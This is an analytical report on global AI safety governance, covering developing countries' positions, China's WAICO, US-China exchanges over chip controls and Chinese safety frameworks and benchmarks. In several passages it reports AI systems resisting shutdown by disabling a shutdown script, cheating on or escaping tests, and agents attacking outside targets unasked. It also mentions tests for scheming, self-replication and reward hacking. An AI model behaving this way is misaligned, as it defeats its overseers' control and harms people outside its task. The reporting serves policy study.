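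In Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, the leaders of BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, issued a statement on AI governance. They agreed that global rules should reduce the risks of AI and meet the needs of developing countries, and they wanted the UN at the centre. They emphasised national sovereignty and access to technology much more than the governments at Bletchley had.

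| Text | What it keeps | What it changes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Union strategy, 2024 | Safe and secure use, and measures to reduce risk | Adds environmental harm and risks to African values | A category for catastrophic misuse or loss of control |
| Brazilian Senate bill, 2024 | Risk assessment, and documented tests for some models before release | Defines systemic risk by effects on rights | Thresholds for dangerous capabilities |
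| BRICS statement, 2025 | Safety and risk reduction as principles | Gives priority to the UN, sovereignty and access | Thresholds for dangerous capabilities |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Shared tools and benchmarks | Speaks of "secure and trusted" AI | The word "safety" and tests before release |

All four texts still address risk to some extent. Their main omission is the part of the Western agenda that applies only to frontier models.

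### What China offers

China presents its proposals as an answer to the demands of developing countries. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it combined safety norms with a complaint about American policy. It called for a risk-based testing system and for AI to remain under human control. It also asked for more representation for developing countries and opposed technological monopolies and exclusive blocs.

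China's Premier Li Qiang announced the Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025. According to *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026), its 13 points include cooperation on safety, computing infrastructure, data standards and sustainable development. Li also proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 countries founded in Shanghai a year later.

SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese technical standards, summarises WAICO's founding agreement in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. WAICO's aims include reducing risks and promoting "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI". Its three work priorities are to build capacity in developing countries, match countries that need AI with suppliers, and support the UN, and none of these is mainly about safety. A government may join simply to get training or technology,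 so membership is weak evidence that it accepts Chinese safety norms.

The United States now also offers developing countries technology, without asking them to accept international safety rules in return. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes a speech in New Delhi in which Kratsios, the White House science adviser, promoted American technology as a route to "strategic autonomy" for independent countries. His government will help to finance exports, include partner countries' own AI companies in the packages it sells, and send volunteers through a new Tech Corps. In the same speech, he repeated that the United States rejected global governance of AI.

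### Who has joined WAICO

WAICO's founding members include Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Pakistan, Russia and South Africa. It had 38 members by 19 August 2026, according to *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). Basu observed in May that developing countries had not backed it. That changed within two months as developing countries signed on, but Basu's broader point that they prefer to deal with several powers at once has held up well.

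SESEC names 37 of the members, including China. Of the other 36, 18 also endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which the United States had signed. Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya had also signed the British-sponsored Bletchley Declaration, and Kenya belongs to the network of safety institutes. These three governments do not seem to decide which AI texts to endorse based on who sponsors them.

Governments have said little in public about why they joined WAICO. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan, speaking as a guest at a ceremony hosted by China, praised China's leadership and said that WAICO could become a leading institution for AI, according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. SESEC notes that most members have limited technological capabilities, which gives them a clear interest in training and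 shared technology. Cuba, Iran and Russia also face American sanctions, so they have fewer alternatives than Brazil or Kenya.

Analysts quoted in *Indonesia's AI ambitions test US-China balancing act* (Yuniar, 2026) warn that Indonesia could lose access to American models and technology by joining. In August, the US government was drafting a letter telling 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps.

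India did not join WAICO. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an Indian opinion article, suggests security concerns and India's foreign alignments as possible reasons, and warns that India could become isolated. India's decision may be a source effect, because India treats China as a rival and Pakistan was a founding member. A year earlier, India had signed the BRICS statement, which has similar themes and China's support. But Brazil hosted the meeting that produced that statement, whereas China proposed WAICO and hosts its headquarters.

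The comparison is imperfect, because a statement commits a country to much less than membership of an organisation does. India also wants to lead the Global South, and by July 2026 it belonged to Pax Silica, so its government would have had reason to stay out even if it did not distrust China. Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, which are also BRICS members, do not treat China as a rival, yet neither is on SESEC's list.

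### Do people see China's proposals as hegemonic?

Some analysts accuse China of trying to dominate global rule-setting, as others accuse the West of doing. Basu argues that China wants global AI rules to mirror its own authoritarian ones, and he expects China to use WAICO to coordinate members' positions at the UN. He also points out that a Chinese language model could censor political content wherever a foreign government uses it. SESEC compares WAICO with the Belt and Road Initiative and asks whether members will adopt Chinese standards in practice.

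Similar doubts exist in Russia, a founding member. Сытник (2026), an adviser on Russia's role in BRICS, asks in *Интеллектуальное большинство* whether WAICO will turn the Global South's numerical majority into technological strength or extend China's influence. Сытник also notes that each member has one vote in the council. Members are supposed to decide by consensus, or by a two-thirds majority if that fails. If all 38 voted, a proposal would need 26 votes, so China would have to persuade 25 other countries.

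Even with formal equality, a member that relies on Chinese models, data centres and training may hesitate to oppose China in the council. SESEC reported that WAICO had not yet settled its leadership, so it was too early to judge how much control China would have.

Among government officials, Thigo came closest to this criticism when he said in New Delhi that the "global north" of AI consists of two countries and a few companies. He did not name the countries, but he almost certainly meant the United States and China. Kenya joined WAICO five months later, so concern about concentrated power did not stop it from accepting an offer from China.

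China's emphasis on sovereignty may help explain why such worries don't deter governments. A position paper China submitted to a UN meeting in July 2026 says that countries have the right to "independently choose their paths" in digital technology. This principle reassures governments that fear foreign rules. It also gives every government, including China's, a reason to refuse outside evaluators, which could weaken the testing norm China itself has proposed.

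### Rejection, localization or bargaining

Developing countries do not appear to have rejected AI safety as a Western imposition. They attended the Bletchley summit, and Nigeria has shown interest in shared testing tools. In joint statements at the UN, they have asked for fair inclusion and capacity-building, which are complaints about who decides and who benefits. Some governments may privately think that safety is a pretext, but few have said so or acted on that belief.

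Localization explains more, especially in domestic rules. The African Union borrowed European vocabulary and reorganized the risks around African concerns. Brazil kept pre-release testing and tied it to rights. In New Delhi, local researchers with government support adopted evaluation and changed what it measures. These cases resemble Acharya's examples from Southeast Asia.

A norm can change so much that it no longer serves its original purpose. A government that tests chatbots in 22 languages has adopted a safety norm, but not the one Western governments designed to prevent catastrophes. Counting every reference to "trustworthy AI" as uptake would exaggerate how far frontier safety norms have spread.

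Bargaining best explains which organisations countries join. Governments that want chips, training and influence have reason to accept offers from both rivals, and half of China's partners in WAICO also endorsed the New Delhi text. In return, Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026) write in *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means for the Future*, developing countries offer their resources, land and access to their populations to help companies expand AI. Supporting a safety text is one of the smaller concessions a government can make in that exchange.

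Bargaining does not explain everything, since no foreign power rewards Brazil for making developers document their tests. The American letter could help separate bargaining from domestic concerns. If countries leave WAICO when Washington threatens their access to technology, they probably joined it for similar benefits. If they keep their own safety rules whichever side they choose, those rules probably reflect domestic concerns.

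### Immediate and catastrophic harms

Some safety work addresses both present harms and catastrophic risks, although many criticisms of the safety agenda assume that focusing on catastrophic risks takes attention away from present harms. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argued before the New Delhi summit that safety is essential to the summit's other goals. A ministry that plans to use AI in hospitals needs to know whether a model's test results are reliable, and so does one that worries about biological weapons. Both could get misleading results if the model can recognise a test and behave better during it.

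The work on languages could also serve both purposes. If a developer tests a model's refusals of dangerous requests only in English, and the model answers the same requests in Swahili, the developer has missed a serious security flaw that anyone with translation software can exploit. Researchers in Nairobi who build a Swahili benchmark for health advice could add a set of dangerous requests at modest cost.

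Some proposals already combine access to AI with safety. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* suggests that India provide partner countries with computing credits and multilingual models, with safety standards included from the start. It also proposes reviewing AI systems after deployment to collect evidence of harms and benefits in developing countries. The credits and models would give governments some of the access they want, and the reviews would give safety researchers information that laboratory tests cannot provide.

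Work on frontier risks and work on local harms inevitably compete to some extent, because a small regulator has few staff and a summit has limited time. Testing a model's knowledge of pathogens does not help someone who loses welfare payments because of a faulty algorithm. A developing country could sensibly leave the expensive frontier tests to countries that have frontier developers and use its own staff to look for local harms. But it would then need to see the results of the frontier tests and have some reason to trust them. Kenya belongs to the network through which safety institutes share this work, but most developing countries would have to rely on tests they did not help design.

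## What Washington and Beijing say and agree

Other countries would have to rely on safety tests that depend on what Washington and Beijing will accept. In public, people in each country often describe the other's ideas about AI safety as a way to get ahead. Yet the two governments have talked about AI since 2024, agreed on a rule about nuclear weapons and planned a channel for reporting AI incidents. Amodei's September 2026 essay helps explain why their public statements differ from their agreements. It combined a safety norm with measures against China, and Chinese officials and state media responded within two days.

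### What Amodei asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which could improve faster than people's ability to control it. The second was that a group of OpenAI's agents had, without being asked, attacked outside targets including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had, without halting development.

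His plan has three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

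*Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. He wanted to stop Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. If the United States did all this well, he expected it to "widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years, according to *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (People's Daily Online, 2026).

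### How chip controls change a slowdown

A hypothetical example shows why the two halves of the essay look so different to Beijing. Suppose American models are six months ahead, and each country normally makes one month of progress per month. The table shows where each country would stand after two years.

| Scenario | American progress | Chinese progress | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither slows down | 24 months | 24 months | United States, by 6 months |
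| Both slow to half speed | 12 months | 12 months | United States, by 6 months |
| Only the United States slows | 12 months | 24 months | China, by 6 months |
| Both slow, and chip controls halve China's remaining speed | 12 months | 6 months | United States, by 12 months |

Amodei worries about the third scenario. He told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). A larger lead would let American companies slow down without being overtaken. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic made the related argument that a lead of 12 to 24 months would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety.

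A Chinese official would worry about the last scenario, in which China accepts the norm and ends up twice as far behind. Even the equal slowdown slightly disadvantages a country that expects to catch up, because it has to wait longer.

Pressure can produce agreement. The planned American missile defences of the late 1960s gave Moscow a reason to accept limits, but the United States was willing to give up most of its system in return. Amodei did not offer to trade away the chip controls. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he summarised his third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". If China would face the same controls whether or not it slowed down, those controls give it no incentive to slow down.

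### The Chinese replies

On 14 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interest. Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* that the ministry also wanted all parties to work together on AI. Guo did not say whether China would consider slowing down.

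Global Times had given a fuller answer the day before. The Chinese text of its editorial, reposted as 北京日报's *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), accepts that rapid progress in AI has brought safety risks, including a loss of control, and calls these a problem for all humanity. It objects to the order of steps in Amodei's plan, which it calls a "Cold War playbook". Under that plan, the United States would first cut off China's supplies and widen the gap, and only then negotiate a joint slowdown on conditions.

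The editorial also makes the practical argument that, because China is one of the largest and most open suppliers of AI, trying to manage the pace of development without it would raise the risk of losing control and defeat the purpose. Amodei partly agreed, writing that global pacing would require China's cooperation. Finnemore and Sikkink's idea of a critical state leads to the same conclusion.

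Stan reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay "further proof" that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony. The ministry may have been responding as much to Washington's recent accusations of distillation as to the essay, but both it and a newspaper accused the United States of hegemonic rule-setting.

### Did Beijing object to the norm, the speaker or the controls?

The safety norm attracted the least criticism. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) agreed that the world should discuss legitimate safety concerns, but accused American executives of trying to keep their dominance. According to ABC News, Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI because of "a growing need" for cooperation. China's minister of state security had also called for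 faster work on a system to manage AI risks.

But people can accept that a risk is real and still reject a particular remedy. None of these Chinese speakers offered to slow China's development. The Global Times editorial does not mention embedded evaluators, the most concrete part of Amodei's plan, so it does not show whether Beijing would let outsiders into a Chinese laboratory.

The export controls drew the most specific objections. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told Global Times that Amodei contradicted himself by seeking China's cooperation while trying to slow it down. The controls also hinder Chinese AI companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his company's problem is bans on advanced chips, not a lack of money. According to CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, he estimated that Chinese companies need two to four times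 as much computing power to get the same results.

Supporters of the controls acknowledge that they are meant to hold China back. Feith, a former Trump administration official, calls computing power China's main "chokepoint" and says export controls exist to preserve the American advantage. The controls also have a historical link to AI safety. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces them partly to "compute governance", the idea that governments can steer AI by controlling the computing power it needs. Chinese officials therefore have some reason to suspect that an American safety argument may lead to another restriction.

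Pakistan, one of China's partners, has made the connection too. It warned at the UN Security Council in September that measures taken "in the name of safety" must not become a means of denying technology to others (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

There is also some evidence that the speaker's identity mattered. Many of the Chinese commentators discussed Amodei's motives rather than his evidence. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, argued that describing AI as decisive for national security turns an AI company into "strategic infrastructure" and raises its value.

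Two days later, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quoted experts who saw the same motive in Americans who opposed a slowdown. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, said that officials who rejected a slowdown wanted to uphold American hegemony, while companies that proposed one wanted to stop their competitors from catching up. If both positions count as containment, an American could hardly say anything about the pace of AI that these experts would believe. This resembles reactive devaluation, but Amodei and the officials who disagreed with him had all said openly that they wanted to stay ahead of China, so the experts did not have to invent a common motive.

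Americans made similar accusations against Amodei. People's Daily Online quotes the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who said the plan would concentrate enormous power in Anthropic. Suspicion of Amodei therefore doesn't require a foreign rivalry, although Global Times had an obvious reason to choose American critics who agreed with it.

Amodei is also not representative of Americans in general. In 2025 his company, Anthropic, became the only frontier developer to refuse service to companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned from China or other restricted countries, according to Senate testimony by Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra (2025). Chhabra also told senators that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. The same proposal from an American without such a record might have met a milder response.

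Less than two weeks after the essay, the United States proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security, and China agreed. This incident channel was again an American proposal about AI safety, but it did not include new restrictions on China. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that American sponsorship alone was not enough to make Beijing refuse. The existing chip controls also remained in force, so Beijing evidently does not make their removal a condition of every agreement.

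The comparison is far from perfect, because the second proposal came from a government instead of a company and required much less. A country can share information about accidents without slowing down. How much each norm requires of a country may therefore explain part of the difference.

### How Americans invoke China

American officials also treat safety rules as a possible gain for their rival. Trump blamed calls for a slowdown on "very negative forces" and said that "whoever wins AI wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the country would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more willing to hold companies accountable but also stressed the need to stay ahead.

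Some technology executives had promoted this argument for years. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen, in an essay against safety regulation, called Chinese dominance the single greatest risk of AI. Global Times accuses American companies of exaggerating the danger of AI to win protection. Transformer suggests that other companies benefit from the idea of a race with China because they can use it to oppose regulation. Both accounts could be right about different companies.

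However, most of these Americans were objecting to American proposals. If they mean what they say, a new sponsor for a rule wouldn't help much, but proof that China was bound by it would.

When Americans assess China's own proposals, their origin does matter more directly. But the AI Action Plan's complaint about Chinese influence and Basu's warning about WAICO are both claims about who will control an institution, so they could be true even if the institution's founding text is harmless.

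Trump's objection to global rules also isn't only about China. In September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. His diplomats had similarly objected to the UN's scientific panel in February. Two days after the speech, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and added, "That is China's position also." He cited China's supposed agreement to support his own policy, which would be strange if he thought Chinese approval discredited an idea.

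### What the two governments have agreed

| Meeting | Subject | Where the accounts differ | What is in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | AI risks | Washington stressed Chinese misuse of AI, and Beijing stressed American restrictions | Separate summaries, with no joint statement |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | No difference on this point | The same principle in both governments' summaries |
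| New York and Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | Trump wanted AI left as it was, and Xi wanted human control | Separate American and Chinese lists of results |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Guardrails and military AI | Washington reported more agreement than Beijing did | Nothing on the military pledge that Bessent described |

Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, and officials met in Geneva the following May. Chhabra, then at the White House, helped lead the American delegation. The Americans said they had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry and supported a leading role for the UN. Chip controls were therefore already part of the safety talks more than two years before Amodei's essay. No second round followed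 before Biden left office.

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made this commitment in 2022, so China was accepting a norm that its rival had already adopted. The rule applied equally to both countries, and neither had to give up a weapon. Agreeing was probably easy, since few leaders would want to hand that decision to a machine. The commitment covers only the decision itself, so an AI system could still interpret radar signals and wrongly advise a president that missiles were on their way.

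The September 2026 talks began before the leaders' meeting. Bessent met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed the notification mechanism. China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI, although their officials had met in Geneva in 2024. The ministry may have meant the first of a new series.

A channel of this kind could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake this for an attack by the American government because it couldn't quickly tell the difference. A quick message from Washington could explain what had happened and help Chinese engineers stop the agents. But the company would first have to tell its own government, and Beijing would have to believe the message. Each government might also hesitate to report an accident that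 revealed a weakness.

On the morning of 24 September, before meeting Xi in Washington, Trump posted, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", referring to the Department of Justice. Xi, by contrast, said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Roytburg suggests that Xi was borrowing language from speakers at the Security Council the day before. But Xi had used almost the same words in July, and China had called for human control of AI in its 2023 initiative, so he was more likely repeating an established Chinese position.

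Both governments still recorded the practical results, Beijing in Xinhua's list and Washington in a White House fact sheet. In November, Amodei cited the fact sheet and praised the White House for setting up the channel.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi again called for human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Trump also said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but did not say what these were, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Trump's two positions are compatible, because he can oppose a global regulator and still want an arrangement with one other country.

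Bessent went further, saying that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. That would extend the Lima principle from nuclear weapons to every use of military AI and go beyond the REAIM text that both countries had declined to endorse in February. But no written statement released after the talks contained such an agreement, as Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026). Bessent may have been describing a real understanding that neither side was ready to publish, or he may have read too much into Xi's general remarks about human control. Without a text, it is unclear whether "involved" means that a person approves each strike or only supervises the system.

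### What the rhetoric says about motives

Officials speak to several audiences at once. When Chinese officials and newspapers criticised Amodei, Xi was about to visit Washington, and looser chip controls were among his main requests. Calling the controls an obstacle to safety cooperation strengthened his case. Beijing had reason to make this complaint whether or not it cared about AI safety, so the complaint is weak evidence either way.

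Trump's September statements also served a domestic purpose. Less than two months before congressional elections, he was arguing with Americans who wanted stricter rules. Publicly agreeing with Xi about limits on AI would have helped his critics. A private proposal for an incident channel carried less political risk, which may be why Bessent's diplomacy seemed to contradict the president's posts.

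Statements that weaken a speaker's own case are more informative. Global Times described the danger of losing control over AI as real, even though dismissing it as an American invention would have made Amodei easier to attack. The Communist Party's theory journal later issued a similar warning to a mainly domestic readership, so this concern is not just a message for foreigners. Amodei also weakened his case for isolating China when he admitted that a global slowdown would need China's help.

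Actions that require a sacrifice are even better evidence of sincerity. Ma told Global Times that no company would really slow down and that each only wanted the others to do so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in effect replied at the Security Council that his company had slowed development before and would do so again. Outsiders would need evidence of those slowdowns to settle the matter. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators, which is evidence that it is sincere about the first step of the plan. This does not answer the Chinese complaint about export controls, because a company can sincerely want safer AI and also want China to fall behind.

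Beijing's response to a different offer would reveal more about its motives than further speeches could. Washington could propose that both countries admit evaluators to their leading laboratories, and promise to relax specified chip controls once the inspections were working. If Beijing accepted, the controls were probably the main obstacle. If it refused, it might object to the inspections, doubt the American promise or distrust any plan from Washington. Singapore could then present the same plan, adding a neutral body to hold both sides to their commitments, to tell these reasons apart.

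## What Chinese rules and laboratories have adopted

Chinese regulators and scientists began using safety ideas that first became prominent abroad, without waiting for an agreement with Washington. These ideas now appear in official guidance and laboratory tests, but rarely in the rules that determine whether a company may release a model.

### An American definition in a Chinese framework

TC260 writes its AI Safety Governance Framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, with help from state research institutes and companies. The framework isn't binding, but the law scholar Wen Yuheng described it as a ruler that regulators can use to measure a company's conduct, in an interview with the state broadcaster (央视新闻, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026).

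In the first version, TC260 warned that AI could help non-experts obtain weapons of mass destruction. The passage closely follows Biden's executive order of October 2023, which used the same dangers to define the models whose developers had to report safety tests.

| Biden's order, October 2023 | TC260's framework, September 2024 |
|---|---|
| "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" | "greatly reducing the capability requirements for non-experts" |
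| "to design, synthesize, acquire, or use" | "to design, synthesize, acquire, and use" |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles |
| "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" | "automatic vulnerability discovering and exploiting" |
| "a wide range of potential targets" | "a wide range of potential targets" |

The table uses TC260's own English edition, so a translator may have made the match look closer than it is. But translation cannot explain why both texts list the same four steps towards a weapon, followed by the same kind of cyberattack. TC260 gave no source for the passage. It also adapted the list of weapons by dropping radiological ones and adding missiles, which fits the categories in China's export controls.

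TC260 therefore adopted part of a rival president's order within eleven months, taking its description of the danger but not its reporting duty. In the same framework, TC260 condemned "export restrictions" by certain countries. It kept the warning about weapons when it revised the framework in September 2025, eight months after Trump revoked the order.

### How loss of control moved up the list

Loss of control was the last of the ethical risks in the 2024 version of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, where TC260 wrote that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and attempt "to seize control from humans". SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes the 2025 version as more detailed and says it also sets out how to grade risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports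 that the 2025 version made preventing loss of control one of the principles of the whole framework.

The second version also warned that future systems may "pose risks of competing with humanity for control". In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) compared the Chinese text with American company policies, Californian law and the EU's AI Act, and judged that it went furthest on this point. Sheehan and Singer also saw growing concern about the abuse of open-source models. That concern is fairly good evidence of sincerity, because Chinese companies depend heavily on such models.

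TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026) says in its preface that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and asks whether people will still be able to foresee and control where it goes. It calls for research into shared guidelines on catastrophic risk. Its examples of what has already happened include models that cheated in tests or escaped from them, and models that refused to stop after a user told them to shut down and changed or disabled the shutdown script.

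The shutdown example matches tests that the American group Palisade Research published in 2025, in which an OpenAI model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down. The escape example matches the OpenAI incident of July 2026. TC260 does not name OpenAI in either example. It had no need to hide the name from Chinese readers, since Beijing Daily (北京日报) used it two weeks later when reporting on the UN scientific panel's brief on the incident. Standards bodies often leave out company names, so the omission may mean little. Still, Chinese officials who read the framework will not learn from it that much of its evidence came from the United States.

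### Where Chinese and American documents overlapped

The most systematic comparison of the two countries' texts is *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). It covers 44 documents, 30 from China and 14 from the United States, collected in April 2024, before the first version of the framework. They include laws, technical standards, company white papers and papers introducing new models. The paper excludes international declarations to focus on what each country tells its own people.

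The researchers read the documents in the original languages and labeled 430 passages by the risk or policy each covered. Two of them then independently judged how far the countries agreed on each subject, and settled differences between their judgments by discussion.

| Overlap | Risks | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users, unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety, consulting a range of groups |
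| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities, bias, weak cybersecurity, fragile or unexplainable systems | Evaluations, red-teaming, outside audits, registration of models |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure, liability, limits on data or computing power |

American and Chinese practice differed greatly despite the moderate rating for dangerous capabilities. American developers said in their policies and technical reports that they needed to test for such capabilities. Chinese developers knew about these tests, and Tencent described them in a white paper, but the researchers found no sign that Chinese companies ran them systematically. Baichuan, for example, published tests of its models' general abilities and alignment but none of dangerous capabilities.

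The closest Chinese equivalent came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute. It tested models' responses about hazardous chemicals, but classed the topic as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. A content test checks whether a model produces forbidden material, whereas a capability test checks whether it makes a weapon easier to build than an ordinary internet search would. A model could pass a content test by refusing to answer and still be dangerous, because users of an open-weight model can train it to stop refusing.

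TC260 seemed unsure where to address chemical and biological weapons. It mentioned them in a 2024 safety standard for companies and removed them from a later draft, but included them in the non-binding framework.

The study has two weaknesses. The researchers did not measure how consistently different people would mark the same passages. Federal agencies and the White House supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, many of them from Biden's order, so the study partly compares China with a policy that the United States has since abandoned.

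### Testing since 2024

Chinese companies have since made more specific promises. In December 2024, 17 of them, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments under an industry alliance guided by the industry ministry. They promised to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards, including by red-teaming. A new version in July 2025 also covered risks from misuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed.

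*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) treats these commitments as a domestic version of those companies made at the Seoul summit. Only three Chinese companies had signed the Seoul text by then, first Zhipu and later 01.AI and MiniMax. A Chinese sponsor attracted far more signatures than a foreign one, as Acharya's theory of localization would predict. But the Chinese text was also easier to sign, because it lacked the Seoul text's promises on thresholds for severe risks.

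State-backed institutes have gone further than the companies. In November 2025 CAICT published tests of 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series, and rated two of them high-risk. Among other things, it measured how often people without professional skills could obtain complete code for an attack. This measure tests capability and, like Biden's order, covers help to non-experts.

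In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, published a framework with two kinds of threshold. When a model approaches a "yellow line", its developer should add safeguards and oversight. A "red line" marks an unacceptable risk, which can lead the developer to restrict the model's development or release. The biological red lines include making it easier to acquire and spread harmful biological agents. The laboratory recommends measuring this partly with WMDP and LAB-Bench, two sets of test questions written by American researchers. It has also tested leading models for seven dangers, including hacking, self-replication, scheming against their developers and collusion with other models.

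*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest Chinese benchmark so far. The team, based mainly at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, tested 22 models on 94 kinds of risk, using both ordinary questions and five techniques for tricking a model into misbehaving. Most models did well on familiar problems such as hate speech and privacy, but much worse on risks from autonomous agents, scientific misuse and loss of control.

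A Beijing institute ranked the Claude models from Amodei's company, Anthropic, as the safest, followed by DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models. Several of the institute's categories for agents, including "reward hacking" and "scalable oversight", are terms from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper whose lead author was Amodei. Chinese scientists use his technical vocabulary even if Chinese officials and state media reject his policies.

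These benchmarks mostly cover models that are already public, so they do not show that Chinese developers run such tests before release or act on the results. When TC260 released the third version of its framework, Wang Zhiwei, an official at one of the CAC's technical centres, said that China urgently needed regular professional testing of safeguards, contaminated training data and hidden flaws in open-source components. Another expert at the launch described a system in which companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results and regulators would carry out spot checks. If it works as described, outsiders would begin to check companies' claims, though they would not necessarily test for dangerous capabilities.

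### The scientists who built a Chinese counterpart

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) calls itself China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. It links universities, state-backed laboratories and research groups under the ministry of industry, with Tsinghua University in Beijing at the centre. When Singer and colleagues studied it in mid-2025, it appeared to have no staff or budget of its own and did not test models. Its main purpose was to represent China in international discussions.

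In 2023 several Chinese scientists signed an international statement that called AI a possible extinction risk, and some attended the Bletchley summit, where Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, Max Tegmark, an American-based physicist and safety campaigner, made comments that led Chinese panellists to welcome the idea of a Chinese institute. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become that institute. The government avoided choosing between them by supporting a network, which debuted alongside the Paris summit in February 2025.

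The people behind it had influence both at home and abroad:

- Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award in computer science, taught at Princeton before moving to Tsinghua. He helps to convene a series of dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists.
- Xue Lan advises China's cabinet and leads an international master's programme. He chaired the official body that called in 2021 for AI to remain under human control.
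- Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, runs a Tsinghua centre that has long held talks with American think tanks.
- Zeng Yi has briefed the UN Security Council on AI and directs the Beijing institute that built the ForesightSafety benchmark.

These Chinese experts resemble the Soviet scientists who carried the American case against missile defence to Moscow, but they also argue in public. Chinese and American researchers also write papers together. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers. Most American papers in the field, however, have no foreign co-author.

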